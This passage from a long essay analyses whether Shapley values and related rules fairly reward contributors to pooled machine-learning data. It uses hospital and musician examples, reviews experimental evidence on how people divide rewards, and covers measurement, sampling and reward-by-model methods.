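Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the whole coalition. This requirement is convenient when there is a fixed sum of money to pay out, but it does not follow from a principle of desert. The value function is defined only over the data contributors, so efficiency assigns all the credit for the model to them, although the engineers who designed it and the patients who were scanned may deserve some. If the reward is a copy of the model, there is no fixed total for the shares to match.

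Symmetry requires equal shares for two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition. Desert strongly supports this if contribution is the only desert base, since equally deserving people should get equal rewards. Someone who bases desert on effort would disagree if one contributor had labelled its scans with great care and the other had just been lucky.

The null player axiom gives nothing to a contributor who would add nothing to any coalition. This follows if desert depends on contribution, but not if it depends on effort or cost. A hospital whose scans duplicate another's is not a null player, because its scans would add value if it joined before the other hospital.

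Additivity requires that, when a model has more than one use, a contributor's share of the combined value equal the sum of its shares in the separate uses. Suppose the 8 points in the hospitals' example consist of 4 for diagnosing adults and 4 for diagnosing children. Either hospital alone could supply all 4 adult points, so v(1), v(2) and v(1,2) are all 4. For children, the hospitals' contributions do not overlap, and the values are 3, 1 and 4. The Shapley value gives the hospitals 2 and 2 for adults, and 3 and 1 for children. These add up to the same 5 and 3 as before.

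Additivity is useful in practice because it lets Yang and colleagues calculate Shapley values for each test case separately and then add them up. It also prevents disputes over whether to divide credit in one calculation or several. Under the stand-alone rule, the hospitals would get 5 and 3 if they divided the credit separately for adults and children, but 4.67 and 3.33 if they divided it all at once, so hospital 2 would have a reason to insist on a single calculation. Few people would think that what hospital 2 deserves depends on how many calculations the pool does. Still, desert does not clearly require additivity, since someone could reasonably hold that a hospital deserves extra credit if its data help with every task.

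A defender of desert may therefore prefer another way to derive the Shapley value. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that strong monotonicity can replace both the null player axiom and additivity (recounted in d'Eon and Larson 2020, *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*). Under this condition, a contributor's share must not fall if none of its marginal contributions fall. Each share then depends only on the contributor's own marginal contributions, which is close to what desert by contribution means. Chen lists a related property of the Shapley value, called "deservedness", by which a contributor who adds at least as much as another to every coalition gets at least as large a share.

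The Shapley value still gives credit for additions that never happened, which is awkward if desert depends only on the past. If hospital 1 built its model in 2020 and hospital 2 joined in 2023, they actually added 7 and 1, but the Shapley value also counts an order in which hospital 2 came first. When a pool trains on everyone's data at once, there is no real order, so averaging over all possible orders is a sensible way to avoid picking one. Even where there was a real order, it may reflect only who answered an email sooner. But a founder who took a risk before anyone else would join has a better argument for receiving the full 7.

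### Two rivals: the Banzhaf value and the core

The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power, also averages marginal contributions. It gives equal weight to every coalition a contributor could join, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which contributors could join. With two contributors the results are the same, so the hospitals still get 5 and 3. With three or more, the Banzhaf values may not add up to the total, so they have to be rescaled before they can be used to divide money.

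The core is the set of divisions in which no coalition gets less than it could earn by itself. For the musicians, the three duos must get at least $800, $600 and $400. Only one division of the $900 meets these conditions, and it happens to match the leave-one-out division.

| Rule | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 | $900 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 | $900 |
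| Core | $500 | $300 | $100 | $900 |
| Banzhaf value | $475 | $375 | $275 | $1,125 |

The core is empty in the hospitals' example because hospital 1 would need at least 7 points and hospital 2 at least 5, but there are only 8 to divide. Pooling may still be worthwhile, since the points measure the quality of a model that both hospitals can use. If the points were dollars, the hospitals would do better apart.

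De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the core has moral appeal because it respects the property rights of individuals and groups, but it can be harsh as an account of desert. In another of their examples, a trio of musicians earns $400. Musician 1 could earn the same amount with either of the others, but musicians 2 and 3 could earn nothing without musician 1. The only division in the core gives musician 1 everything, because musicians 2 and 3 can undercut each other. The Shapley value gives musician 1 about $267 and the others about $67 each. Since musician 1 would also earn nothing alone, a division that leaves the others with nothing reflects bargaining power more than contribution.

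### Sen's objection: nobody produced a separate part

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought the search for individual contributions was confused. In 1982 he reviewed a book by the economist Peter Bauer, who defended unequal incomes on the ground that people normally produce what they earn. Sen replied that production is nearly always interdependent. Bruenig (2012), in *Further rebuttal of just desert theory*, quotes him as saying there is no obvious way to decide how much of an output comes from labour, raw materials and machinery respectively. Bruenig gives the example of a car, which depends on tens of thousands of inputs, many of them made with other inputs.

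Sen knew that economists use marginal products to divide a joint result. In passages reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), he accepts that marginal products help decide where to put additional resources, but argues that they do not "show" which resource has "produced" how much. He says that treating them as if they did confuses a marginal impact with a total contribution, and calls the result a fiction that is "more convenient for some than for others".

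The hospitals' example supports him. The model would lose 3 points if hospital 1 left, but this does not show that hospital 1 produced 3 of the 8 points. By the same reasoning, hospital 2 would have produced 1 point and nobody would have produced the other 4. In the example of the scans and the diagnoses, each hospital would have produced the entire model.

Bauer answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He denied having said that people in an open society get their just deserts, and complained that Sen gave no criterion of his own for judging incomes, including incomes from joint production. Sen responded that joint production is a central moral issue only for people who base their morality on productivity. That is a fair reply to Bauer, but it doesn't help a pool whose members have already agreed to reward contribution.

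A better defence accepts that no part of the model belongs to either hospital, but denies that desert requires such a part. Two people who do the same job carrying a piano upstairs plausibly deserve equal thanks, even though they cannot say which part of the lifting was whose. The Shapley value extends that kind of comparison to people whose roles differ. Its shares also always add up to the total, which avoids the inconsistent accounting that Sen criticised.

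Equal shares and stand-alone shares also add up to the total, so adding up cannot be what makes the Shapley value correct. The hospitals' data show that hospital 1's contribution is at least the 3 points the pool would lose without it and at most the 7 it could achieve alone. Settling on exactly 5 requires deciding that the hospitals should share the overlapping points equally. That is a reasonable moral judgment, but nobody could discover it by examining the model. A pool can therefore defend paying hospital 1 $50,000 as a fair division, but not, as Clark would, on the grounds that it returns what hospital 1 made.

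Sen also objected that Bauer treated owning productive resources as the same as being productive. Bruenig takes this to an extreme by imagining that Mitt Romney had given his investments to a pet cat, which would then have "made" $21 million in 2010. Bauer answered that putting resources to work is productive, not owning them. But the Shapley value credits whoever brings the data. If a broker bought hospital 2's archive and put it into the pool, the broker would get the same 3 points, and nothing in the rule would require the broker to share them with the people who made the scans.

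### When someone else supplies similar data

Suppose a third hospital joins, and its scans contain the same information as hospital 1's. The joint model is still worth 8. Hospitals 1 and 3 now have Shapley values of 2.83 each, and hospital 2 has 2.33. Hospital 1's payment falls from $50,000 to about $28,300, although its data and conduct have not changed.

Hospital 1's share seems to fall because of a fact about hospital 3. This appears to conflict with the aboutness principle, Feinberg's condition that a desert base must be a fact about the deserver.

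The principle is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person satisfies it by having the property in question, and some properties involve other people or things. Even an innocent man whose punishment would deter crime satisfies it, because the usefulness of punishing him is a fact about him. Similarly, having data that add little to what the pool already has is a property of hospital 1. The Shapley value therefore satisfies the principle, as would many poor desert bases.

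The more serious question is whether a reward for contribution should depend on this kind of comparison. The prize in an essay competition clearly should, because the winner would not deserve it if someone else had entered a better essay. But a student whose essay deserves an A still deserves it after a classmate hands in one just as good. Hospital 1 has a strong complaint if payment for data is like a grade, but none if it is like a prize.

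Part of that complaint applies to any rule that divides a fixed total. Hospital 3 adds nothing to the 8 points, so whatever it gets must come from the others. Hospital 1's share would also fall under an equal split, from 4 to 2.67, and under the stand-alone rule, from 4.67 to 2.95. But hospital 1's share also falls relative to hospital 2's, and this is peculiar to rules based on marginal contribution. It used to be two-thirds larger and is now only about a fifth larger. Under the stand-alone rule, the ratio between them would still be 7 to 5.

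A defender of the Shapley value can reply, as to Sidgwick, that redundant scans are less useful. Before hospital 3 joined, the pool would have lost 3 points without hospital 1. Now it would lose none, and only hospital 2 contributes anything unique.

The defender can also reduce the problem by attaching dates to the claims. Suppose hospital 3 joins in the pool's second year. The first year's income came from a model that only hospitals 1 and 2 trained, so they can divide it 5 to 3 permanently. Only income from the later model has to be split three ways. Hospital 1 then never has to give back anything it already deserved, though its future share still depends on who else joins.

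Hospitals 1 and 3 together now get 5.67 points for information that earned hospital 1 only 5 on its own, so a contributor could be tempted to submit copies of its data under another name.

### How impartial people divide money

De Clippel and Rozen tested whether people with nothing to gain would divide money as the Shapley axioms require. They ran three versions of an experiment at Brown University, with 286 deciders in total. In the quiz version, three recipients answered trivia questions to earn imaginary objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle frame. An object was worth money only when combined with another recipient's; for example, a pair of shoes might be worth $15. The deciders saw what each pair of recipients and all three together could earn, but not the quiz questions or the objects. They then split the total however they liked.

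Each decider faced seven such problems and earned a dollar for each, whatever they chose. The experimenters paid the recipients according to one decision picked at random. In the random version, recipients received the same objects by chance instead of earning them. In the musicians version, deciders read about the musicians and divided imaginary earnings ten times as large.

The experimenters dropped 12 people who had split the money unequally even when the three recipients were interchangeable. On average, the others chose divisions between an equal split and the Shapley value. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in the quiz and random versions, and 0.61 in the musicians version. For example, when the trio earned $900, the average division was about $374, $296 and $231, compared with Shapley values of $400, $300 and $200.

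The average choices respected symmetry, gave more to recipients who added more, and were mostly consistent with additivity. But they clearly violated the null player axiom. In one problem, the first two recipients could earn $60 without the third, who added nothing to any combination. The third still got an average of $11.34 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the random version. At most about a third of the deciders gave the third recipient nothing.

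People disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. De Clippel and Rozen matched each person to the closest of several rules. In the musicians version, about 20% were closest to equal splits and another 20% to the Shapley value. In the quiz version, 38% were closest to equal splits and only 5% to the Shapley value. Most of the rest fell between the two, and a few people in each version were closer to other rules from game theory.

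Comparing the quiz and random versions is a weak test of whether people care how a contribution came about. People who reward desert should put more weight on contributions that the recipients earned, yet the two versions gave nearly identical results. But the deciders did not know how hard the quiz was or how the answers affected the amounts, and de Clippel and Rozen suggest that many may have treated the earned amounts as if they were random. The musicians version made the contributions easier to picture and moved people's choices closer to the Shapley value, though no recipient's money was at stake.

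In all these problems, a recipient alone could earn nothing. In their follow-up, d'Eon and Larson asked people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to divide 60 gold pieces among three imaginary players of a video game. These players could often earn gold alone, which makes the follow-up closer to a data pool, since data contributors can usually train some model alone. After removing careless answers, d'Eon and Larson had 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another.

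People gave much more weight to these solo amounts than the Shapley value does. In one problem, Alice could earn 20 pieces alone, while Bob and Charlie could earn 5 each. Bob added enough in combination with the others that he and Alice both had Shapley values of 25, while Charlie had 10. Yet most answers fell between an equal split and giving everything to Alice. The experimenters shuffled the names, so the names cannot explain this. The equal split was again popular, and at least 25 of the 75 people chose it in each problem of the first experiment. One participant explained that video-game players usually share their loot evenly.

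People often violated additivity. Some problems differed only in what the players could earn alone, and under that axiom these differences should not have changed the division. People gave the same answer in 58% of these comparisons, and most of those answers came from people who always split equally. Only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a null player. But 89% of the divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second followed the weaker rule that someone who never adds less than another person should not get less. Chen calls this rule deservedness.

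Popular opinion cannot settle what anyone deserves, and people may have given some of the money to null players out of kindness. But a pool that adopts the Shapley value should expect arguments about the amounts. Hospital 1's members are likely to see easily that 7 is more than 5, but have much more trouble seeing why they should lose over $20,000 because a third hospital has the same scans.

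## Measuring contributions in real models

To compute Shapley values, a pool needs a value v for each coalition. It usually finds v by training a model on the coalition's data and measuring the model's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of test cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

Measuring contributions takes judgment, because someone has to choose the test patients, the score and the training procedure. Each choice can move money from one contributor to another, and often nothing in the data shows which choice is right.

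### Choosing the test patients

In the diabetes example from Sim and colleagues, one hospital cares most about women and the other about young patients. Suppose hospital 1's records raise accuracy by 10 points for older women and 2 points for young men, while hospital 2's records raise it by 2 points for older women and 10 points for young men. For simplicity, we assume the gains add up. A company pays $120,000 for the model, and the hospitals divide the money by contribution.

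| Test patients | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% older women, 20% young men | 8.4 points: $84,000 | 3.6 points: $36,000 |
| Half older women, half young men | 6 points: $60,000 | 6 points: $60,000 |
| 20% older women, 80% young men | 3.6 points: $36,000 | 8.4 points: $84,000 |

The hospitals' data are the same in every row, so whoever picks the test patients decides which hospital deserves more. The right mix of test patients depends on whom the hospitals are supposed to be helping, which is not a statistical question. If desert depends on benefit to others, as Miller holds, the test set should resemble the people the model will serve. That would favour hospital 2 if the company runs clinics for students.

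But if the test set has a realistic mix of patients, hospitals earn little credit for data on rare diseases. A disease that affects one patient in 1,000 would account for one patient in a test set of 1,000. A hospital that supplied every useful scan of it could then raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The pool could give that patient more weight if the disease is deadly, but choosing how much more would be a moral judgment.

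### Information gain

Sim and colleagues avoid the test set altogether by measuring information gain:

v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_C)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D_C is the pooled data of coalition C, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the parameters before training, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

For example, suppose a model has only one parameter, the average effect of a drug on blood pressure. Before seeing any data, the hospitals' uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with a variance of 100. Each patient's reading also has noise with a variance of 100. After n patients, the bell curve's variance falls to 100/(n + 1), and the information gain in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of n + 1. Three patients give 1 bit, 15 give 2 bits and 63 give 3 bits. A hospital with 15 patients therefore counts as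 worth twice as much as one with three, although it has five times as many patients.

This method needs no agreement about test patients and no assumption about future ones, but it isn't neutral, because it credits any reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, whether or not patients would benefit. It also relies on the model being right about the noise. In the blood-pressure example, the gain depends on how many readings a hospital supplies, not on their values, so a hospital whose monitor always reads ten points too high would get full credit. Sim and colleagues say that validation accuracy would be the better measure if all the parties could agree on a validation set, though they think such agreement is unlikely.

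### Choosing the score

Hospitals that agree on the test patients may still disagree about how to score the model. Two common measures for diagnostic models are accuracy and the F1-score. Accuracy counts every correct answer equally. The F1-score combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, so it doesn't count healthy patients whom the model correctly clears.

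*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) reports Shapley values for individual training examples under both scores and compares the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, so the choice of score hardly mattered there. It was −0.19 on data about Titanic passengers and −0.47 on a credit dataset. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of −0.47 means that the two scores put roughly three-quarters of all pairs of examples in opposite order.

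The Banzhaf value did much better on those two datasets, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.87. But on another dataset, Pol, its correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.67 for the Shapley value, so switching to the Banzhaf value doesn't guarantee stability.

The pool also has to decide what very small coalitions are worth, although nobody would build a model from their data. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of a standard regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables, which has no unique solution for a coalition with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could defend either switching to a different method for those coalitions or counting them as worthless.

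The Shapley value gives each coalition size equal weight, so coalitions with fewer than 100 of the 1,000 records determine a tenth of the average. Their effect on the result can be even larger, because the first few records often change a model most. Diehl and Wilson tested different cut-offs below which a coalition counted as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, the median record's payment could rise by about five times the average payment, and some payments could rise by 15 times the average. If the average record earned $10, the choice of cut-off could change a typical record's payment by about $50.

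These results concern single records, but Diehl and Wilson found that the choice of scoring rule could also shift the total for a randomly chosen tenth of the records. A hospital with thousands of records therefore can't assume that the differences will cancel out. Diehl and Wilson warn that a biased evaluator could, with little effort, find a defensible rule that favours a chosen group. The method also gives an honest evaluator no way to choose among the defensible rules.

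### Noise in the test set

Errors in the validation set can change payments even when the training data stay the same. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) studied a simple model that classifies each new case using the five most similar training examples. Exact Shapley values are quick to calculate for such models. They added random noise only to the features of the validation cases. They used one artificial dataset with two overlapping classes and six real ones, including credit card defaults and newsgroup posts.

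The random noise consistently moved the training examples' values towards zero and left fewer of them positive. In tests with only two validation cases, the number of examples with positive values fell by about 700 when both cases lay well inside their class. It fell by about 500 and 300 in the other two arrangements, where at least one case lay near the boundary between the classes.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to a change in which training examples are most similar to each test case. Near a class boundary, the noise mixes examples that help with examples that hurt, so their credits shrink. Further inside a class, the noise leaves fewer examples with a net positive effect.

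If every value shrank by the same fraction, each contributor's share of a fixed sum would stay the same. But a contributor loses the whole payment for an example whose value falls from slightly positive to zero. This could happen in a medical pool, because hospitals might make their test records less precise to protect patients.

Shen and colleagues propose a correction that stretches the noisy values and then shifts them until the right fraction is positive. It brought the results much closer to the original ones on all seven datasets. However, the correction uses the original values to decide how far to stretch and shift, and a pool with only blurred test records would not have them. The study covers only nearest-neighbour models, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown.

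### The cost of trying every coalition

A pool of n contributors has 2^n coalitions, counting the empty one. If training one model takes an hour, an exact calculation takes about six weeks of computing for 10 contributors and about 120 years for 20.

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley in 2019. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), it was the first method to use Shapley values for training data. In the same year Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, offered several faster approximations. The basic shortcut is permutation sampling, which works as follows:

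1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one contributor at a time, retrain the model and record how much each addition changes the score.
3. Repeat with new random orders and average each contributor's results.

Data Shapley also stops partway through an order once further additions barely change the score, and counts the remaining contributions as zero.

Sampling 100 random orders of 20 contributors requires training at most 2,000 models, or 83 days of computing at an hour per model. The result is an estimate, and its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a hospital's contribution typically varies by 3 points from one order to another, the standard error after 100 orders is 3/√100, or 0.3 points, and halving it takes 400 orders.

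This still takes far too much computation for large language models, which may take months to train once. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, a method that avoids retraining. At each small step of training, it estimates how much each example changed the model's error on the validation set, then adds up these effects over the run. Its most efficient version takes hardly any longer than ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues applied it to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

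In-Run Data Shapley suits a backward-looking idea of desert better than methods that retrain the model, because it measures an example's effect on the model actually trained on the pool. But the credit then depends partly on timing. An example may receive little credit because it came up late in training, after the model had learned the same thing from someone else's data.

The method also has practical limits. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that it needs the validation data before training starts. This is inconvenient, but it stops anyone from choosing the test cases after seeing who would benefit. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), the original version works with the training procedure stochastic gradient descent but does not extend directly to Adam, another popular procedure.

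Local Shapley, a method by Yang and colleagues, saves time differently, by ignoring training examples that cannot affect a given prediction. In a nearest-neighbour model, for example, only the training examples close to a patient matter for that patient's diagnosis. If 10 of 1,000 examples matter, there are 1,024 subsets to consider instead of about 10³⁰¹. The method also trains a model on each subset only once, even if several test cases need it.

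When the examples that Local Shapley ignores have a small effect, the error in an example's value is at most half of their combined effect on its marginal contribution. The bound is half because, in a random order, an ignored example joins before the one being valued half the time. Local Shapley works less well for models in which almost every training example affects every prediction.

Another approach for language models measures contributions in a much smaller substitute. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, train a simple text classifier on different combinations of sources and estimate Shapley values from 64 random orderings of the sources. They then scale the results to the size of the large model by multiplying every source's value by the same factor, which cannot give extra credit to a source that only a large model can learn from. They acknowledge that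 the small classifier may rank sources differently from the large model. They also tried influence functions, which estimate an example's effect with a formula instead of retraining. In several subject areas, these tended to rank the sources in the opposite order from their measured usefulness to the small classifier.

### When two contributors are too close to call

Two contributors with identical data have the same Shapley value, but their estimates can differ because they appear at different positions in the random orders. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, observed this in experiments and proposed weaker fairness conditions that an estimate can meet. Equal contributors must, with a stated probability, receive estimates within a stated margin of each other. If the margin allows each estimate an error of 10%,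 two contributors each worth 5 points could receive estimates up to 1 point apart.

The data can add more randomness. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) describes hospitals that each hold a million patient records but supply a random batch of 500 at a time. Each new batch gives a new Shapley value, so a hospital has a range of possible values.

Jia and Pei tested this with ten contributors on artificial data and on measurements of 4,898 white wines, which they divided among the contributors by alcohol content. With 10 fresh sets of batches and 100 random orders for each, the typical error in a contributor's average value for the wine data was about 0.01. The whole model could score at most 1, so the mean value across the ten contributors was at most 0.1, and the error was at least a tenth of that. Using 200 sets of batches reduced the variance by 94% and the typical error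 by about three quarters. This required training 200,000 models instead of 10,000, which is practical for the simple regression they used but not for most medical models.

Suppose a pool uses 100 random orders and gets values of 5.2 and 4.8 points for two hospitals, each with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.2 points. The pool therefore can't tell which hospital contributed more, and has no good reason to pay one of them $4,000 extra at $10,000 a point. With 1,600 orders, the same gap would have an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6, and the first hospital would have a real claim. (If both estimates come from the same orders, the errors are not independent. The pool should then calculate the difference in each order and base the interval on those differences.)

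More sampling does not remove disagreements that come from the training procedure. In federated learning, the server can use several rules to combine the contributors' updates, the best known being Federated Averaging. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight such rules in more than 20,000 training runs on image data, with three or five contributors. In some of the runs with three contributors, changing the rule moved half of the total reward to or from a single contributor. Most of the rules produce about equally accurate models, so contributors have strong reasons to disagree about which rule to use, because it affects their payments, and they cannot settle the matter by comparing accuracy.

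Geimer and colleagues also compared the measured shares with shares based on dataset size. Most of the eight rules came closer to the size-based shares than an equal split did when the datasets differed greatly in size, but an equal split came closer than all eight when the datasets were almost the same size. Size is a reasonable standard in these experiments because all the contributors' images came from the same collection, but it would be a poor one for hospitals whose scans differ in quality.

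To steady the results, *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) had the server pick one of five rules at random in each round and averaged 30 complete training runs. The estimates varied at least four times less than those from eight separate rules, and the averages were closer to size-based shares in 33 of 36 settings. But the extra runs take a lot of computation, and someone still has to choose the five rules. A contributor who does well under a sixth rule could object to its exclusion.

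### One contributor in a very large pool

As a pool grows, each contributor's Shapley value usually gets smaller, because there are more people to share the credit. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast this happens. They keep one contributor's data fixed and add others at random from the same population. With I contributors in total, the fixed contributor's value is approximately:

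(n / n̄) × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

Here n is the contributor's number of records, n̄ is the average number, and c measures how far the contributor's data differ from the rest of the pool in a way that improves the model. The fractions appear because a dataset of average size makes up about 1/k of the data when it joins k others, so its effect shrinks in proportion. The expression falls as (log I)/I, a little more slowly than an equal share would.

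For a contributor of average size with a c of 10 points, the formula gives about 2.8 points in a pool of 10, 0.52 in a pool of 100 and 0.075 in a pool of 1,000. Twice as many records of the same kind would double each figure.

A contributor whose data look just like the rest of the pool has a c of zero, so this part of its value is also zero. That seems harsh, since a pool may need many ordinary contributors. It follows partly from how Tamine and colleagues define v, which depends on the mixture of records and not on how many there are, so doubling everyone's data does not change it. Ordinary contributors would do better under a value function that increased with the number of records. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not cover models with complex training procedures. The terms that the formula leaves out also shrink only slightly faster than the formula itself,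 so it is a rough guide even for 1,000 contributors.

Small values are harder to measure fairly. An error of 0.05 points is less than 2% of a contributor's value in the pool of 10, but about two-thirds of a contributor's value in the pool of 1,000. Tamine and colleagues show that the relative error keeps shrinking as the pool grows if the number of random orders grows faster than I²/(log I)², where I is the number of contributors. That expression increases about 44-fold when a pool grows from 100 contributors to 1,000. In their simulations with up to 3,500 contributors, permutation sampling did better than this worst case suggests, because additions to a large pool vary less. But each order also requires more models in a larger pool, so individual payments could easily cost more to calculate than they are worth.

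### Paying fairly when measurements are uncertain

Random errors may cancel out for a hospital that gets a new estimate every month for ten years, but a hospital that gets a single payment may lose $10,000 because of an unlucky set of random orders. Nothing about its conduct or its data makes it deserve that loss, so a pool that pays by contribution should try to limit such errors and tell its members how large they are.

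The pool can first agree on v before anyone knows the results, and explain why it chose those test patients and that score. It can then check whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking. Tamine and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a robustness measure for this. If accuracy and the F1-score rank the hospitals in opposite orders, more computation will not resolve the conflict, and the members have to decide which errors matter more.

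Computing time also needs to be divided fairly. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving each extra calculation to the contributor whose estimate is currently least reliable, instead of giving everyone the same number. This tends to make the estimates about equally reliable, so no contributor bears much more risk of an inaccurate estimate than the others.

Publishing an interval with each value shows the members how much to trust it. Xu and colleagues turn such intervals into price ranges. They measure a source's worth in three ways and set the interval's width by how much the results disagree. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.6 and give an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. If the price rises linearly from $10,000 at a score of 0 to $20,000 at a score of 1, the price range is about $13,000 to $19,000. Xu and colleagues describe the interval as a rough indicator, not a calibrated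 one. It can be narrow just because all three measures are wrong in the same way.

A range does not determine a payment, however. The pool could put contributors into bands and pay everyone in a band equally. But suppose three hospitals have values of 6, 5.5 and 5 points, and the pool can only distinguish differences of more than 0.7. It can then distinguish the first hospital from the third, but not the second from either. However it groups them, it will either pay two hospitals differently without good evidence or ignore a difference it has evidence for.

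Moving every payment part of the way towards an equal split avoids sharp cutoffs. If real differences between contributors are typically about as large as the measurement errors, a standard statistical rule would move each value halfway to the average, so estimates of 7 and 3 points would become 6 and 4. This reduces the error on average, and it is consistent with Geimer and colleagues' finding that equal pay works best when contributors are nearly alike. But a hospital that actually contributed 7 points would get less than it deserves, so the pool should adjust the values less as its measurements improve.

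Contributors also need a way to appeal, ideally to someone who did not make the original calculation. If a hospital could ask for a new estimate and keep whichever was higher, every hospital would have a reason to appeal. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the higher of two estimates is too high by about 0.17 points on average, or $1,700 at $10,000 a point. Averaging the two estimates removes this advantage. Appeals about the choice of v need a different procedure, because recalculating would use the same v. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreeing on the scoring rule by consensus, recording how the evaluator chose it, or having regulators limit the acceptable choices in each field.

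A contributor who appeals a payment may not be able to see all the evidence, because detailed contribution scores could reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the data. Adding noise to the scores would protect the patient, but *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) finds that the noise needed to hide one record would probably overwhelm that record's measured value. A hospital that wants to check its payment record by record may therefore need an independent auditor to examine the scores for it.

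## Rewarding contributors with better or worse models

A pool can reward its contributors by giving better copies of the model to those who contributed more. Sim and colleagues do this without using money. They argue that a hospital mainly wants better predictions for its own patients, and that a collaboration set up by a government may have no revenue to share. Charging contributors to join would not solve this, because some with valuable data could not afford the fee.

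### Rewards that add up to more than the model is worth

Hospitals 1 and 2 have a joint model worth 8 points. Because a model is non-rival, each hospital can have a copy, and the rewards then total 16. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires them to total 8, so Sim and colleagues replace it with two weaker conditions. Feasibility means that no contributor gets a model worth more than v_N, the value of the model trained on everyone's data, since a better one would need data that nobody has. Weak efficiency means that at least one contributor gets a model worth v_N.

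They also require individual rationality, so each contributor's reward must be worth at least as much as the model it could train alone. Their fairness condition has four parts, two of which are the null player and symmetry axioms. The third, strict desirability, requires that a contributor get a better model than another if it adds at least as much to every coalition and more to at least one. The fourth, strict monotonicity, requires that a contributor's model improve, if a better one is possible, when its data become more valuable to some coalition and nothing else changes. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) applies the same conditions to contributors that share a summary statistic instead of their records.

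These conditions determine who gets the better model but not how much better it should be. Hospital 1's model must be worth more than hospital 2's, but hospital 2's could be worth anything from 5, the value hospital 2 could achieve alone, to just under 8. A desert principle that requires proportional rewards therefore needs a more precise condition.

### From exact proportion to equal copies

Sim and colleagues set the value of each contributor's model as follows:

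r_i = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v_N

Here φ_i is the contributor's Shapley value, φ_max is the largest Shapley value in the pool, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the pool chooses. The largest contributor always gets a model worth v_N. If ρ is 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. As ρ falls, the other contributors' models improve, and at 0 everyone gets the same model.

The hospitals have Shapley values of 5 and 3, and their joint model is worth 8:

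| ρ | Hospital 1's model | Hospital 2's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In the first row, hospital 2 gets a model worth 4.8, although it could train one worth 5 on its own. Individual rationality requires 8 × 0.6^ρ to be at least 5, so ρ can be at most log(5/8) / log(3/5), or about 0.92. In a larger pool, each contributor sets an upper limit on ρ in this way, and the lowest limit applies.

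The shortfall comes from the overlap between the datasets. Hospital 2's Shapley value is only 3 because it shares credit for the 4 points that either hospital could supply. Scaling the Shapley values by 1.6 gives hospital 1 a model worth 8, but raises hospital 2's only to 4.8, which is still below 5. Exactly proportional rewards can therefore be impossible even when pooling would help everyone. If the pool requires them, hospital 2 will leave, and hospital 1 will have only its own model, worth 7.

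A group of contributors may also do better by leaving the pool together. In Sim and colleagues' experiment with three parties, the models would be worth about 94.6, 80.0 and 84.2 at ρ = 1, and each party would do better than it would alone. But parties 2 and 3 hold data from opposite halves of the range, and together they could train a better model than either would get from the pool. Preventing this requires lowering ρ until party 3's model is as good as the one it could build with party 2.

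Rewarding hospitals with models also changes what happens when a third hospital arrives with the same data as hospital 1. When the hospitals were dividing money, this cost hospital 1 over $20,000. With model rewards at ρ = 1, hospital 1 still gets a model worth 8, so it no longer has a complaint, and hospital 3 gets one worth 8 too. The value of hospital 2's model rises from 4.8 to about 6.6, because the largest Shapley value falls from 5 to 2.83 while hospital 2's own falls only from 3 to 2.33. But hospital 2's data are the same as before and the joint model is no better, so it is hard to explain why hospital 2 would now deserve a much better model.

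### Weakening a model with noise

To produce a model of a chosen value for each contributor, Sim and colleagues add random noise to the other contributors' data before training, adjusting the amount until the information gain matches the target. The central party could instead train each model on a subset of the pooled data, but there are far too many subsets to search, and perhaps none would give exactly the right value.

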